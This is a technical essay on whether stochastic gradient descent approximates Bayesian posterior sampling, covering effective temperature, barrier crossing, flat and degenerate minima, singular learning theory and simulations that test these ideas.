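If a model with a million parameters is trained at a learning rate of 0.1 on batches of 1,000 examples, and the gradient variance σ² is 10^-4 per coordinate, the effective temperature is 0.1 × 10^-4 / 2,000 = 5 × 10^-9 nats.

The noise floor is much higher. In equilibrium, the jitter raises the average loss by T/2 in each direction, whatever the curvature, because a steeper valley confines the parameter to a correspondingly smaller range. Over d directions, the total increase is dT/2, or 0.0025 nats. The table compares these figures with two other measures of noise, assuming that the loss varies by about 1 nat from example to example.

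| Quantity | Formula | Size in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chance variation in average loss from batch to batch | 1/√B | 0.03 |
| Noise floor | dT/2 | 0.0025 |
| Typical variation of the full-data loss around the floor | T√(d/2) | 0.0000035 |
| Effective temperature | T | 0.000000005 |

A loss gap of 10^-6 is 2,500 times smaller than the noise floor and 30,000 times smaller than the variation between batches, so an engineer watching the loss curve could not see it. But it equals 200 T, so in equilibrium it counts as 200 nats of evidence, enough to overcome a prior ratio of 2^100 (69.3 nats).

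The larger kinds of noise affect both solutions alike, so they don't hide the gap. Batch losses vary mostly because some examples are harder than others for any network. Adding a random constant to each example's loss would make the batch losses vary more, but it wouldn't change any gradient or T. The noise floor raises the loss equally in both wells, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities. Similarly, a dust grain a thousandth of a millimetre across contains far more heat than the energy needed to lift it by a metre, but in still air it settles on the floor. Its height depends on how the lifting energy compares with the temperature, which sets the energy of a single direction of motion, and not on the total heat inside the grain.

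A gap of 10^-7 gives the opposite result. It counts for 20 nats, too few to outweigh the prior ratio, so SGD favors the slightly worse solution by about 10^21 to 1. After a billion examples, an exact Bayesian would have 100 nats of evidence from the same gap and would favor the better solution by about 20 trillion to 1. For SGD to favor the better solution, the temperature would have to be lower. The break-even gap at these settings is T ln R, or about 3.5 × 10^-7, and bringing it below 10^-7 would require a learning rate below about 0.03 or a batch size above about 3,500.

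These figures rest on two strong assumptions, that all wells are equally wide and that SGD has reached full equilibrium. If one well is 1% more curved than another in each of a million directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of 1.01^500,000, or about 5,000 nats. That is 25 times the contribution of the 10^-6 gap. Such a gap could determine which of two real solutions SGD favors only if their volumes matched extremely closely.

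To reach equilibrium, the parameters need about 1/(ηh) steps to settle in a direction of curvature h, which is 10 million steps at η = 0.1 and h = 10^-6. They also have to move between the wells many times. If a barrier separates the wells, the low temperature needed for a small gap to have much effect also makes each crossing exponentially slow.

### Choosing the noise to match the posterior

Since 1/T plays the part of the number of examples, SGD would sample from the Bayesian posterior for N examples if T were exactly 1/N. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, arrange this by adding noise on purpose. In the notation used here, their method adds to every SGD step a Gaussian random shift with variance 2η/N in each coordinate, and it includes the prior in the loss. The added noise alone gives a temperature of 1/N. The batch noise is still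 present, so with isotropic noise the total is

T = 1/N + ησ²/(2B)

Only the second term shrinks with the learning rate, so Welling and Teh lower the learning rate towards zero during training, slowly enough that the parameters could still travel any distance. At first the batch noise dominates and the method behaves like ordinary SGD. Later the added noise dominates and the method begins to sample from the posterior.

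In the worked example with a billion training examples, the added-noise term is 10^-9 and the batch-noise term is 5 × 10^-9, so batch noise would make the sampler's temperature six times too high. Reducing batch noise to 1% of the added noise requires lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0002, which makes the parameters move 500 times more slowly per step.

The method's main drawback is that it moves slowly. Welling and Teh estimate that one trip across the posterior takes about N/B steps, or one full pass through the data, and they concede that the method is no "silver bullet". This estimate assumes a posterior without obstacles. For a two-parameter model whose posterior had two peaks, they ran 10,000 passes over 100 data points, and the samples reproduced the posterior accurately. Scherlis and Belrose accept the strong volume hypothesis in principle for this noisy variant of SGD, but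 a language model that sees most of its data once makes far fewer than 10,000 passes.

Mandt and colleagues add no noise and ask which constant learning rate brings plain SGD closest to the posterior. Under the assumptions of their Ornstein–Uhlenbeck analysis (Gaussian noise of constant size, small steps and a quadratic loss), the stationary distribution is Gaussian, and the best learning rate is

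η = 2B/(Nσ²)

where σ² is now the gradient variance averaged over coordinates. Putting this rate into the formula for the effective temperature gives T = 1/N. For a billion examples in the worked case the best rate is 0.02, and any higher rate forgets evidence that the posterior would keep.

Many training runs use momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier steps to each new step. A common setting keeps 90% of the previous step. Mandt and colleagues show that, at the same learning rate, this setting multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, without changing the shape of the distribution.

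Even the best single learning rate can leave SGD's distribution far from the posterior. Mandt and colleagues measured the divergence between the two, which is zero when they are identical. On a regression with 11 features of wines, the divergence was 18.7 with a single tuned learning rate. It fell to 0.7 with a full matrix of learning rates, equal to 2B/N times the inverse of the noise covariance. On protein data with eight features, the divergence fell from 1,000.9 to 1.8. In theory, the full matrix gives exact posterior samples under the same assumptions, but it is impractical for a large network. The large divergences with a single learning rate, in problems with about ten parameters, suggest that one overall temperature describes SGD badly.

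The result is also local. A quadratic loss has a single minimum, so matching the posterior around it doesn't determine how often SGD would end up near a different one. Mandt and colleagues rely on SGD staying near one deep minimum, since they want a stable distribution around it.

Averaging the parameters over time recovers evidence that a single snapshot loses. If the model is correct and the noise covariance equals the curvature, the average over one full pass through the data behaves like a draw from the posterior. But averaging has the same limitation, because the average of positions in two different wells generally lies in neither.

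### Noise that follows curvature

Real gradient noise is far from isotropic. To see what changes, let direction i have curvature h_i and per-example noise variance c_i. In a quadratic valley, the variance of the parameter in that direction is ηc_i/(2Bh_i), and the noise raises the loss by ηc_i/(4B). Each direction therefore has a temperature of its own:

T_i = ηc_i/(2B)

The total noise floor is still easy to calculate, as half the sum of these temperatures, but there is no longer a single T to divide the loss by.

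If a probabilistic model matches the source of its data exactly, the covariance of the gradients and the curvature both equal the Fisher information, so c_i equals h_i. Mandt and colleagues point out that SGD's parameters then have the same variance, η/(2B), in every direction. The posterior's variance is 1/(Nh_i), so the posterior is a hundred times wider in a direction with h_i = 0.0001 than in one with h_i = 1, while SGD's distribution is equally wide in both. Under SGD, points with equal loss can therefore have very different densities.

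Scherlis and Belrose give this as a reason why the strong volume hypothesis fails on small scales. They note that it also fails without noise. If the starting points form a round Gaussian cloud, gradient descent shrinks the cloud exponentially faster along steep directions than along flat ones, and the cloud's log-density never becomes proportional to the loss. Their basin volume hypothesis avoids the problem because it concerns only the choice between basins.

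That weaker version may also fail when the noise is uneven. Suppose two wells are equally deep and equally wide, separated by a ridge 10^-6 nats high. The temperature is 5 × 10^-9 on one side and twice that on the other. In one dimension, the flows balance when the log-density has slope −L′/T at each point, so it falls by 200 nats from the cooler well to the top of the ridge and by 100 nats from the hotter well. In equilibrium, the cooler well's log-probability is therefore about 100 nats higher, although both wells have the same loss and volume. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) solves a related model in which the noise is proportional to curvature. The parameters there behave as if the loss had an extra, noise-dependent term, which makes the flatter of two valleys more likely than it would be at a single temperature.

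Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, trained small image classifiers and compared noise with curvature along the thousand steepest directions. The noise variance grew roughly as a power of the curvature. The exponent was between 0.96 and 1.12 with squared error, and between 1.08 and 1.51 with cross-entropy, the −ln p loss that language models use. At an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has a temperature about 630 times as high. SGD's variance is then about six times larger in the steeper direction, whereas the posterior's would be 100 times smaller.

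Zhang and colleagues trace the pattern to individual examples. The curvature of the average loss is the average of the examples' curvatures, while the noise depends on the average of the squared curvatures, so examples with unusually sharp losses weigh more heavily in the noise. From this they derive an exponent between 1 and 2. The textbook equality of noise and curvature requires the model's probabilities to match the true distribution of labels, but a training set normally gives each image one fixed label.

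Xu and colleagues study which of many equally good solutions this noise selects. They start from an earlier result, that SGD with small steps approximately minimizes

L(θ) + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the batch gradient)

At the bottom of a valley the average gradient is zero, so the second term measures only noise. In the worked example it equals the noise floor, 0.0025 nats. The floor therefore cancels between two solutions only if their gradients are equally noisy. If one has 1% more gradient variance than the other, its penalty is 0.000025 nats larger, which is 25 times the gap of 10^-6. Where training can move from one solution to the other along a low-loss path, a 0.04% difference in gradient variance would offset that gap.

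Xu and colleagues apply the formula to a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Infinitely many choices of matrices produce the same outputs, but their sharpness (the curvature summed over all directions) varies without limit. Minimizing the formula selects a single value of sharpness, whatever the starting point. That value is the lowest possible only if the labels are equally noisy in every output. If one of two outputs is ten times as noisy as the other, a very deep network ends up with roughly ten times the lowest possible sharpness. In the linear case, switching from SGD to gradient descent on all the data stopped the sharpening.

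Small nonlinear networks, including transformers, also became sharper when the label noise was uneven. Xu and colleagues suggest the same happens in language models, because a word such as "the" is much easier to predict than a noun. Their theory covers only the leading effect of a small learning rate and doesn't describe the path of training. Within those limits, it gives a mechanism by which SGD can end up at a narrow solution rather than a wide one with the same loss, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

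The noise can depart from the Langevin model in other ways. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, cites evidence that gradient noise is often heavy-tailed, so that rare, very large steps move the parameters farther than Gaussian noise would. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) treats the noise as random changes in the loss landscape, because each batch has its own landscape, and derives the parameters' motion from the discrete steps without using a continuous equation.

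The noise may even vanish. If a network can fit every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at the solution, so SGD stops there at any learning rate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds this collapse to a point when the labels contain no noise. With noisy labels, the parameters roughly follow the Boltzmann formula, exp(−L/T), after a finite time, though the paper suggests that they too eventually collapse. Measurements that resemble thermodynamics don't prove that the formula applies, because *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) derives one such measured relation from a symmetry of training alone.

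### The learning rate a language model would need

The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* models SGD with the Boltzmann formula and describes the result as tempered Bayesian updating, in which likelihood ratios are weighted differently. In the comments, its author concedes that a rigorous derivation is difficult because the noise may vary from place to place, but expects this variation to have a negligible effect in practice. The exponents that Zhang and colleagues measured make a negligible effect hard to believe.

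The author then tests the formula by calculating the learning rate at which a language model would match the posterior. Mandt and colleagues give this rate as 2B/(Nσ²), where N is the number of training tokens and B is the number of tokens in a batch. The author guesses that σ² is about 1/d, where d is the number of parameters, because normalization inside the network should keep the total size of a gradient near 1. The rate is then about 2Bd/N.

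For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of a million, the formula gives a learning rate of 100,000. Plain SGD would be stable at that rate only if the curvature were at most 0.00002 in every direction. The author calls the result "a pretty bad prediction" and guesses that smaller rates just select for the lowest loss, which is good enough in practice, while larger rates prevent convergence.

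At a more ordinary rate of 0.1, the same formula gives 1/T as 1.4 × 10^18, a million times the number of tokens. The meaning of an effective sample size larger than the dataset depends on whether the model is trained on its data once or many times.

If the model sees each token once, the figure mostly shows that training is too short to reach equilibrium. When noise and curvature are equal, 1/T_i is 2B/(ηh_i), the memory length of a curved direction. If that memory is longer than the whole run, the parameters in that direction are still moving from their starting point toward equilibrium. With a typical curvature of 1/d, they would need about 700 billion steps to settle, but the run has 1.4 million. The odds in such a run therefore cannot have reached R·exp(−δ/T), and the parameters cannot reflect more tokens than the model has seen.

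Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by its typical recent size. If batch gradients consist mostly of noise, that size is σ/√B, and the temperature becomes ησ/(2√B). With the same guess for σ² and a learning rate of 10^-4, 1/T is about 5 trillion, or roughly four times the number of tokens instead of a million times. This rough estimate can't show that Adam samples the posterior, but it suggests that much of the bad prediction comes from applying a formula for plain SGD to models that train differently. Adam evens out the temperatures only partly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the noise, whereas the exact match of Mandt and colleagues requires the full covariance.

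With many passes over the same data, SGD can reach equilibrium in more directions. An effective sample size above N then literally means that the distribution is as sharp as the posterior would be if each example appeared in the dataset several times. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes such distributions, called cold posteriors, which researchers construct deliberately by raising the likelihood to a power greater than 1. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that networks often predict better with a cold posterior than with the exact one. That would be surprising if the prior and the model were right. Proposed explanations include a badly chosen prior, inaccurate sampling and a posterior that underfits the data.

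Counting each example many times amplifies real and accidental differences in loss equally. Suppose the dataset in the worked example has 10 million examples, so that 1/T is 20 times its size, and the losses of two equally good solutions typically differ by 0.01 nats on an example. By chance, one solution will have an average training loss about 0.000003 nats lower than the other. Exact Bayesian updating would favor that solution by about 32 nats. SGD in equilibrium would favor it by about 630 nats, enough to outweigh a prior ratio of 2^100 against it, even though it is no better on new data.

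## Barriers and flat minima in theory and simulation

The equilibrium odds R·exp(−δ/T) apply only once SGD has moved between the competing wells many times. A barrier of higher loss usually separates two wells, and only noise can carry the parameters up it. The longer these crossings take relative to training, the less a small loss gap can affect which well SGD ends up in.

### Kramers escape

In the Langevin model of SGD, the probability density at the top of a barrier of height E is exp(−E/T) times the density at the bottom of the well. Noise therefore carries the parameters to the top in only about one attempt in exp(E/T), and the average time to cross grows in the same proportion. This process is called Kramers escape. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the average time in one dimension as

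crossing time = 2π/√(hk) × exp(E/T)

where h is the curvature at the bottom of the well and k is the size of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier. One unit of time is 1/η steps.

In many dimensions, E is measured along the route whose highest point is lowest. The factor in front of the exponential also depends on the other directions. The average escape time is proportional to the volume of the well divided by the width of the pass, so SGD takes longer to leave a large well with a narrow exit. Mathematicians did not fully prove this version until 2004.

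Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved a similar law for SGD itself, with its finite steps. When the noise is Gaussian and isotropic, the exponent is again the barrier height divided by T. The time to reach the lowest minimum depends on the worst trap SGD can fall into, even if a more direct route avoids that trap. In 500 runs at each learning rate on a function of two variables with three minima, the average time rose exponentially with 1/η at close to the predicted rate. The proof assumes noise in every direction at every point.

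### Why a tiny gap cannot act across a barrier

In the worked example with a million parameters, T is 5 × 10^-9 nats and a loss gap of 10^-6 counts as 200 nats of evidence. If the barrier is as high as the gap, both curvatures are 1, the pass is as wide as the well and the learning rate is 0.1, a crossing takes about 63 × e^200 steps, or more than 10^88. Crossing a barrier a tenth as high still takes 30 billion steps. In a million steps, SGD typically crosses only barriers below about 5 × 10^-8, a twentieth of the gap.

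A higher temperature speeds up the crossing but weakens the evidence. With batches of 50 instead of 1,000, T rises to 10^-7 and SGD crosses the barrier of 10^-6 in about 1.4 million steps. But the gap then contributes only 10 nats of the 69.3 needed to outweigh a prior ratio of 2^100.

The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. In equilibrium, the gap δ outweighs the prior ratio R only if δ/T is larger than ln R, where T is the temperature. If the barrier E is at least as high as the gap, E/T is also larger than ln R, so the crossing time, exp(E/T), is larger than R. For R = 2^100, one crossing would take more than 10^30 units of time. Gradually lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because SGD crosses the barrier only while the temperature is too high for the gap to matter much.

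Low barriers are not enough either if R is a count of separate wells. SGD then has to visit about R wells before it finds the better solution, unless something in the landscape guides it there.

A tiny gap can therefore decide the outcome only if it acts along a path on which the loss never rises, or if it acts early, before the solutions have separated. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) likewise notes that a basin with a high barrier can trap SGD for extremely long times, and that this problem disappears if a path to lower loss never goes uphill. It adds that heavy-tailed noise can lead to a different kind of escape.

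The exponential law also assumes noise of constant strength. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) found that with squared error the noise variance is roughly proportional to the loss itself. The escape time then grows as a power of the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the bottom of the well, so SGD never escapes from a well with zero loss.

When the barrier E is much smaller than the remaining loss L, though, the power law is almost the same as the exponential one. The ratio is 1 + E/L, and the main part of the exponent is B/(ηh), so the time grows approximately as exp(E/T) with T = ηhL/B. Language models are in this situation because they can't predict text perfectly, so their loss stays well above zero.

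Mori and colleagues tested their formula on a small network that sorted images of digits into even and odd. They measured how long the loss took to rise to a threshold, which is easier to observe than a crossing into another well. These times followed the predicted power law with the number of steep directions set to 9, close to their rough estimate of 10.

### Low-loss paths that SGD does not follow

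Barriers may be rarer in large networks than pictures of hills and valleys suggest. Researchers have often found paths of nearly constant, low loss between networks trained from different random starts, but ordinary training rarely moves along them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to the width of the valley.

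When SGD moves along the floor of a valley whose walls have curvature g, noise keeps pushing the parameters slightly up the walls. Where the valley narrows, the walls push them back towards the wider part. On average, this has the same effect as adding (T/2) ln g to the loss for each steep direction. (The toy model of Di Carlo and colleagues gives T ln g because it leaves out a factor of one half.) Physicists call this push an entropic force because it comes from the amount of room available.

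Dividing the extra term by T cancels the temperature, so each steep direction multiplies the probability by 1/√g. If the curvature doubles in 200 directions along the way, SGD is 2^100 times less likely to be in the narrower part than in the wider part, even if the path is level. The 200 nats from the gap of 10^-6 would offset a doubling in only about 577 of a million directions.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested the idea on networks that classify small photographs. They found low-loss paths between pairs of trained networks and measured a sharp rise in curvature away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them, moving them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made them drift faster, as one would expect if noise causes the drift.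 The effect was even stronger with Adam and SGD with momentum than with plain SGD. The search methods may have missed wider paths, so the experiment doesn't prove that every route between two solutions narrows.

Another of their experiments tested how early in training a network settles into one region. They trained one network for some time, then made copies and continued training each on differently ordered data. If the copies split very early, a barrier of higher loss lay between them at the end of training. If the copies split somewhat later, that barrier mostly vanished, but a hump in curvature remained. The network therefore settled early in training into one of the regions separated by loss barriers.

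This leaves little time for a weak advantage to have an effect. In the earlier example of a constant slope, it took 100 million examples for a gap of 10^-6 to stand out from the noise, and would take far more to move the parameters along the path. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* also finds that SGD learns the strongest patterns first in these networks, and that noise changes the timing of the stages but not their order.

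### Watanabe's free energy

Exact Bayesian updating also favors solutions that take up a large volume of parameter space, and singular learning theory describes how strongly. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can be equally good.

The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient λ. Around a solution, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss is θ² in one direction, it stays below ε for |θ| < √ε, so λ is 1/2. For a quadratic valley in d dimensions, λ is d/2. If the loss is θ⁴ in one direction, the volume shrinks only as the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. This minimum is more degenerate, meaning flatter than any quadratic valley. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity measured near one solution.

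After n examples, the posterior around a solution is concentrated on parameters within about 1/n of its lowest loss. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the data contribute a factor of exp(−nL), where L is the average loss. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−free energy), where the free energy is approximately nL + λ ln n. Between two solutions with equal loss, Bayesian updating favors the one with the lower λ. As n increases, a better fit eventually outweighs any difference in λ, because nL grows linearly and λ ln n only logarithmically. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the full formula, which also includes a slower-growing term and a bounded random remainder.

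Suppose that one solution's λ is lower by 1,000 and its loss is higher by δ. The posterior prefers this roomier solution as long as

δ < 1,000 × ln n / n

The limit is about 2 × 10^-5 nats with a billion examples and about 2.8 × 10^-8 nats with n = 10^12, where ln n is 27.6. A gap of 10^-6 nats is therefore too small to matter at first, but the posterior switches to the better-fitting solution after about 24 billion examples.

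R was a fixed number in the simple Bayesian formula. Here the roomier solution's advantage grows as n^1,000, because increasing n restricts the posterior to a thinner layer of parameters around each solution. At 10^12 examples, the ratio is about 10^12,000.

The same reasoning applies to SGD in equilibrium under isotropic noise, with 1/T in place of n. In the worked example, SGD would be more likely to be found at the roomier solution if that solution's loss were worse by less than about 10^-4 nats. This limit is about 3,500 times the limit for the posterior on 10^12 examples.

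The theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, as *Math for AI safety* notes, so real SGD may not follow such a rule. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, with only a conjectured link to the stages of SGD training.

### A steady state limited by accessibility

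*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, ICLR 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect the two. It starts from the observation that late in training, the parameters spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. The typical distance a particle moves in open water grows as √t, where t is time. For the weights of a trained network, it tends to grow as a smaller power of t, as it does for water seeping through clay.

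In this comparison, the regions of low loss are the pores in the clay. The local learning coefficient describes how much room the pores offer, and the spectral dimension describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of them. Together they determine a diffusion coefficient D, which replaces the effective temperature. In the steady state, the probability density of parameters within a region is proportional to exp(−L/D).

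Raising this density to the power nD gives exp(−nL), the Bayesian likelihood, so SGD's steady state is a tempered posterior. Since D depends on the local geometry, the weight of the evidence can differ between regions, and SGD concentrates on regions it can reach easily. D does not automatically fall as n grows, so the evidence saturates in this model too.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume large batches, a small learning rate, a locally constant λ and the existence of a steady state. They also assume that a single D describes all directions, but their argument for this is weak. They show that the differences between directions shrink as the learning rate falls, but this is because all the noise shrinks. The ratios between directions don't change, and a single temperature failed for curvature-dependent noise because of those ratios.

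The main test used 512 artificial data points in two interlocking crescents. A small network was trained from 500 random starts, and the solutions were grouped into clusters to compare how often SGD reached each one with an approximate posterior. Before tempering, SGD favored one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After tempering, the two distributions almost matched, with a divergence of 0.009.

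The agreement is less impressive than it looks in the figure. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale that determines D by comparing predicted and observed SGD distributions. They also approximated the posterior with Welling and Teh's noisy sampler, which they started from some of SGD's best solutions, so the sampler could easily have missed regions that SGD never reached. The result therefore supports a correspondence only among the solutions SGD finds.

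They also tracked the weights of small language and vision models. For three language models trained on simple children's stories, a power law explained about 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance travelled. But they estimated the spectral dimension from the same curves, so the close fit is evidence for slow diffusion, not for the link with the posterior. The theory doesn't explicitly cover Adam, and in their tests the relation between λ and distance travelled was much weaker for Adam than for SGD.

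### Drift towards more degenerate solutions

When several solutions all have exactly zero loss, the gradient does not steer SGD towards any particular one. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, finds that isotropic noise still produces a systematic drift towards the more degenerate solutions.

One case of Larsson's two-dimensional example is the loss x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes. The loss rises as the square of the distance from the horizontal axis, so λ is 1/2 there. It rises as the fourth power of the distance from the vertical axis, so λ is 1/4 there and the low-loss region is wider. If SGD starts on the horizontal axis, the valley around it widens towards the origin, and the entropic force pulls it that way. The pull is proportional to 1/x₁, so it increases without limit as x₁ approaches zero. Once SGD reaches the vertical axis, it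 stays there and keeps moving up and down.

The drift is so slow that, at the settings of the worked example, SGD would take about a billion steps on average to reach the origin from a distance of 1.

Larsson extends the analysis to any real-analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. The zero-loss set splits into pieces according to λ, and the calculations suggest that SGD moves through one piece until it meets a more degenerate one. It would end in the most degenerate piece it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set, even if a more degenerate solution exists elsewhere.

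Larsson proves that certain integrals describing the random motion converge as the learning rate shrinks. The proof does not show that the motion itself converges, or that the movements on separate pieces join into one process. It also covers only isotropic noise and solutions with exactly equal loss, so it does not show how a small loss gap along the way would compete with the drift. The noise assumption is a serious restriction, since *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found that noise that varies with the parameters describes SGD more accurately in those networks.

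### Four simulated landscapes

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace simulated ordinary SGD on loss landscapes simple enough to compare the results with the posterior. Each model multiplies its input by a polynomial Q(w) of one or two parameters, and the target output is zero plus random noise. Apart from constants, the loss is Q(w)². Because the labels are noisy, individual examples still have errors even at the best parameters.

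The first landscape is one-dimensional, with loss (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴. It has an ordinary quadratic minimum on the left and a degenerate minimum on the right. Corlouer and Mace ran SGD 10,000 times from random points between the two. Within 500 steps, almost all runs that started in the left well crossed the barrier to the degenerate minimum. The posterior also concentrates there, though its exact shape differed from the distribution of SGD runs.

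These crossings don't look much like Kramers escape at a fixed temperature. Moving the minima farther apart raised the barrier, yet SGD escaped more easily because the left-hand minimum also became sharper. Batch size had only a small effect. The curvature at that minimum is about 336, or 168 if we include the simulated loss's factor of one half. At a learning rate of 0.01, the learning rate times the curvature (ηh) is about 3.4 or 1.7, and SGD becomes unstable at 2. The large steps probably overshot the sharp well. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) similarly found that continuous-time theory underestimates how quickly SGD leaves sharp minima.

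The second landscape has the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², which is zero along the line w₁ = 0. The origin is the most degenerate point on that line. SGD zigzagged towards the origin because noise pushed it off the line, where the downhill direction pointed partly towards the origin. The runs slowed down as they approached, and after 5,000 steps their distribution still didn't match the posterior. Corlouer and Mace conjecture that both distributions would concentrate at the origin in the limit of infinite time.

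In the third landscape, (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, both minima are degenerate, and the one at w₀ is more degenerate. With more data, the posterior moves entirely to w₀. No SGD run that started in the well at −w₀ left it, with or without momentum. More runs ended at w₀, but only because its basin of attraction was larger, so more runs had started there.

The fourth landscape has the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ and shows that SGD can get stuck without any barrier. Its zero-loss line is the same as in the second landscape, but is now degenerate in both directions. The posterior again concentrates at the origin. SGD reached the line and then stayed at a constant distance from the origin.

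The shape of the noise explains the difference. Near a minimum in these models, the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, so a direction without curvature has almost no noise. The sideways curvature kept SGD moving in the second landscape, but in the fourth, the noise vanished in every direction as SGD approached the line. Under isotropic noise, Larsson's formula would give a pull of 1/w₂ towards the origin on the same line, so the choice of noise model reverses the prediction.

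Real networks have far more directions than these models, and even a few with some curvature might let SGD escape. Corlouer and Mace also point out that their models are linear in the data, unlike most networks, and that developers rarely train large language models until they settle at a minimum. The simulations are best read as counterexamples to the idea that SGD always finds the solution with the lowest λ.

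### Motion along symmetric directions

Noise can move the parameters in some directions without changing the network's outputs. In the earlier example of a path through two layers, the path's strength is the product of two weights, a and b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the product the same, so the loss stays exactly constant.

Let g be the slope of a batch's loss with respect to the product ab. The gradient is then bg for a and ag for b, and one step of SGD changes a² − b² to

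(a − ηbg)² − (b − ηag)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

Full-batch gradient descent barely changes this difference when the steps are small, and it stops at a minimum because g is zero there. In SGD, g keeps fluctuating from batch to batch. Because g² is never negative, slopes of either sign shrink the difference, and the two weights become equal in size. If g has a standard deviation of 1 on single examples, then at η = 0.1 and B = 1,000 the difference falls by a factor of e about every 100,000 steps.

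*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of continuous symmetries, noise drives the parameters towards a single balance point that doesn't depend on where training started. The class includes a symmetry in the attention layers of transformers, where changes to two weight matrices can cancel. The balance point can also lie at infinity. For instance, if a network normalizes a layer's output, the overall size of that layer's weights doesn't affect the network's output, and noise makes the weights grow indefinitely unless weight decay limits them.

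In a matrix-factorization problem, SGD ended where the theory predicted, while gradient descent on all the data from the same starting point reached a solution that differed by an order of magnitude. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) extends the approach and argues that such forces break continuous symmetries but preserve discrete ones, such as swapping two identical neurons.

This motion is a third influence on where SGD ends up, besides the loss and the volume of each solution at initialization. It can change how quickly a weak advantage grows, although it can't directly favor one set of outputs, because the outputs stay the same along a symmetric direction. When the loss has a slope with respect to the product ab, a step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b². With a = 1 and b = 10^-6, that sum is about 1. If noise first makes both weights 0.001, the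 product is the same but the sum is only 2 × 10^-6, so the product initially grows half a million times more slowly. Its growth accelerates as both weights increase, but under a constant slope it still takes about ten times as long to reach 1 as it would have with the unequal weights.

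## Measurements of noise and temperature in trained networks

The formula T = ησ²/(2B) gives the effective temperature only if gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. Real networks violate both conditions, so researchers have looked for ways to measure a temperature, or at least the noise that produces it.

### Temperature from loss and entropy

Physicists define temperature as the change in a system's energy per unit change in its entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. For SGD, the average training loss replaces energy, and the entropy is that of the parameter distribution. This definition agrees with the Boltzmann formula because the distribution exp(−L/T) minimizes the average loss minus T times the entropy. At that minimum, a small increase in entropy raises the average loss by T times that increase.

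In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities in convolutional networks trained to classify the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Normalization makes the outputs of these networks depend only on the direction of the weight vector, so a given step turns a long vector less than a short one. To keep the effective learning rate constant, they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step. Each run took 1.6 million steps at one of 28 fixed learning rates, with batches of 128. They estimated the entropy from the distances among 1,000 snapshots of the weights. This is far too few snapshots to find the true entropy in so many dimensions, but the temperature depends only on differences in entropy between runs.

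In a network too narrow to fit all the training examples, the loss and entropy both levelled off, at higher values for higher learning rates. The temperature was positive and rose smoothly with the learning rate. A network eight times as wide behaved similarly at rates between 0.001 and about 0.005, though its temperatures were much lower. At rates below 0.001, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout the run. For these runs, Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated the temperature from successive changes during training, and it declined steadily towards zero.

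The wide network could fit nearly every example, and gradient noise vanishes where each example's own gradient is zero. A toy loss on the surface of a globe shows how the noise depends on whether all the examples can be fit at once. Each example is satisfied by every point on its own great circle. Two great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD settled exactly on a crossing point. Three generally have no point in common, so with three examples SGD kept jittering around a compromise. The wide network fell between these two cases. Its noisy gradients shrank only as the 0.78 power of the full gradient, so the full gradient shrank faster than the noise. On smaller training sets the exponent approached 1, the value for a network that can fit every example exactly.

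A loss gap δ between two solutions counts as δ/T, so a temperature T near zero favors the slightly better solution if the gap stays fixed. But if both solutions fit every training example, both training losses approach zero, and the gap disappears along with the noise.

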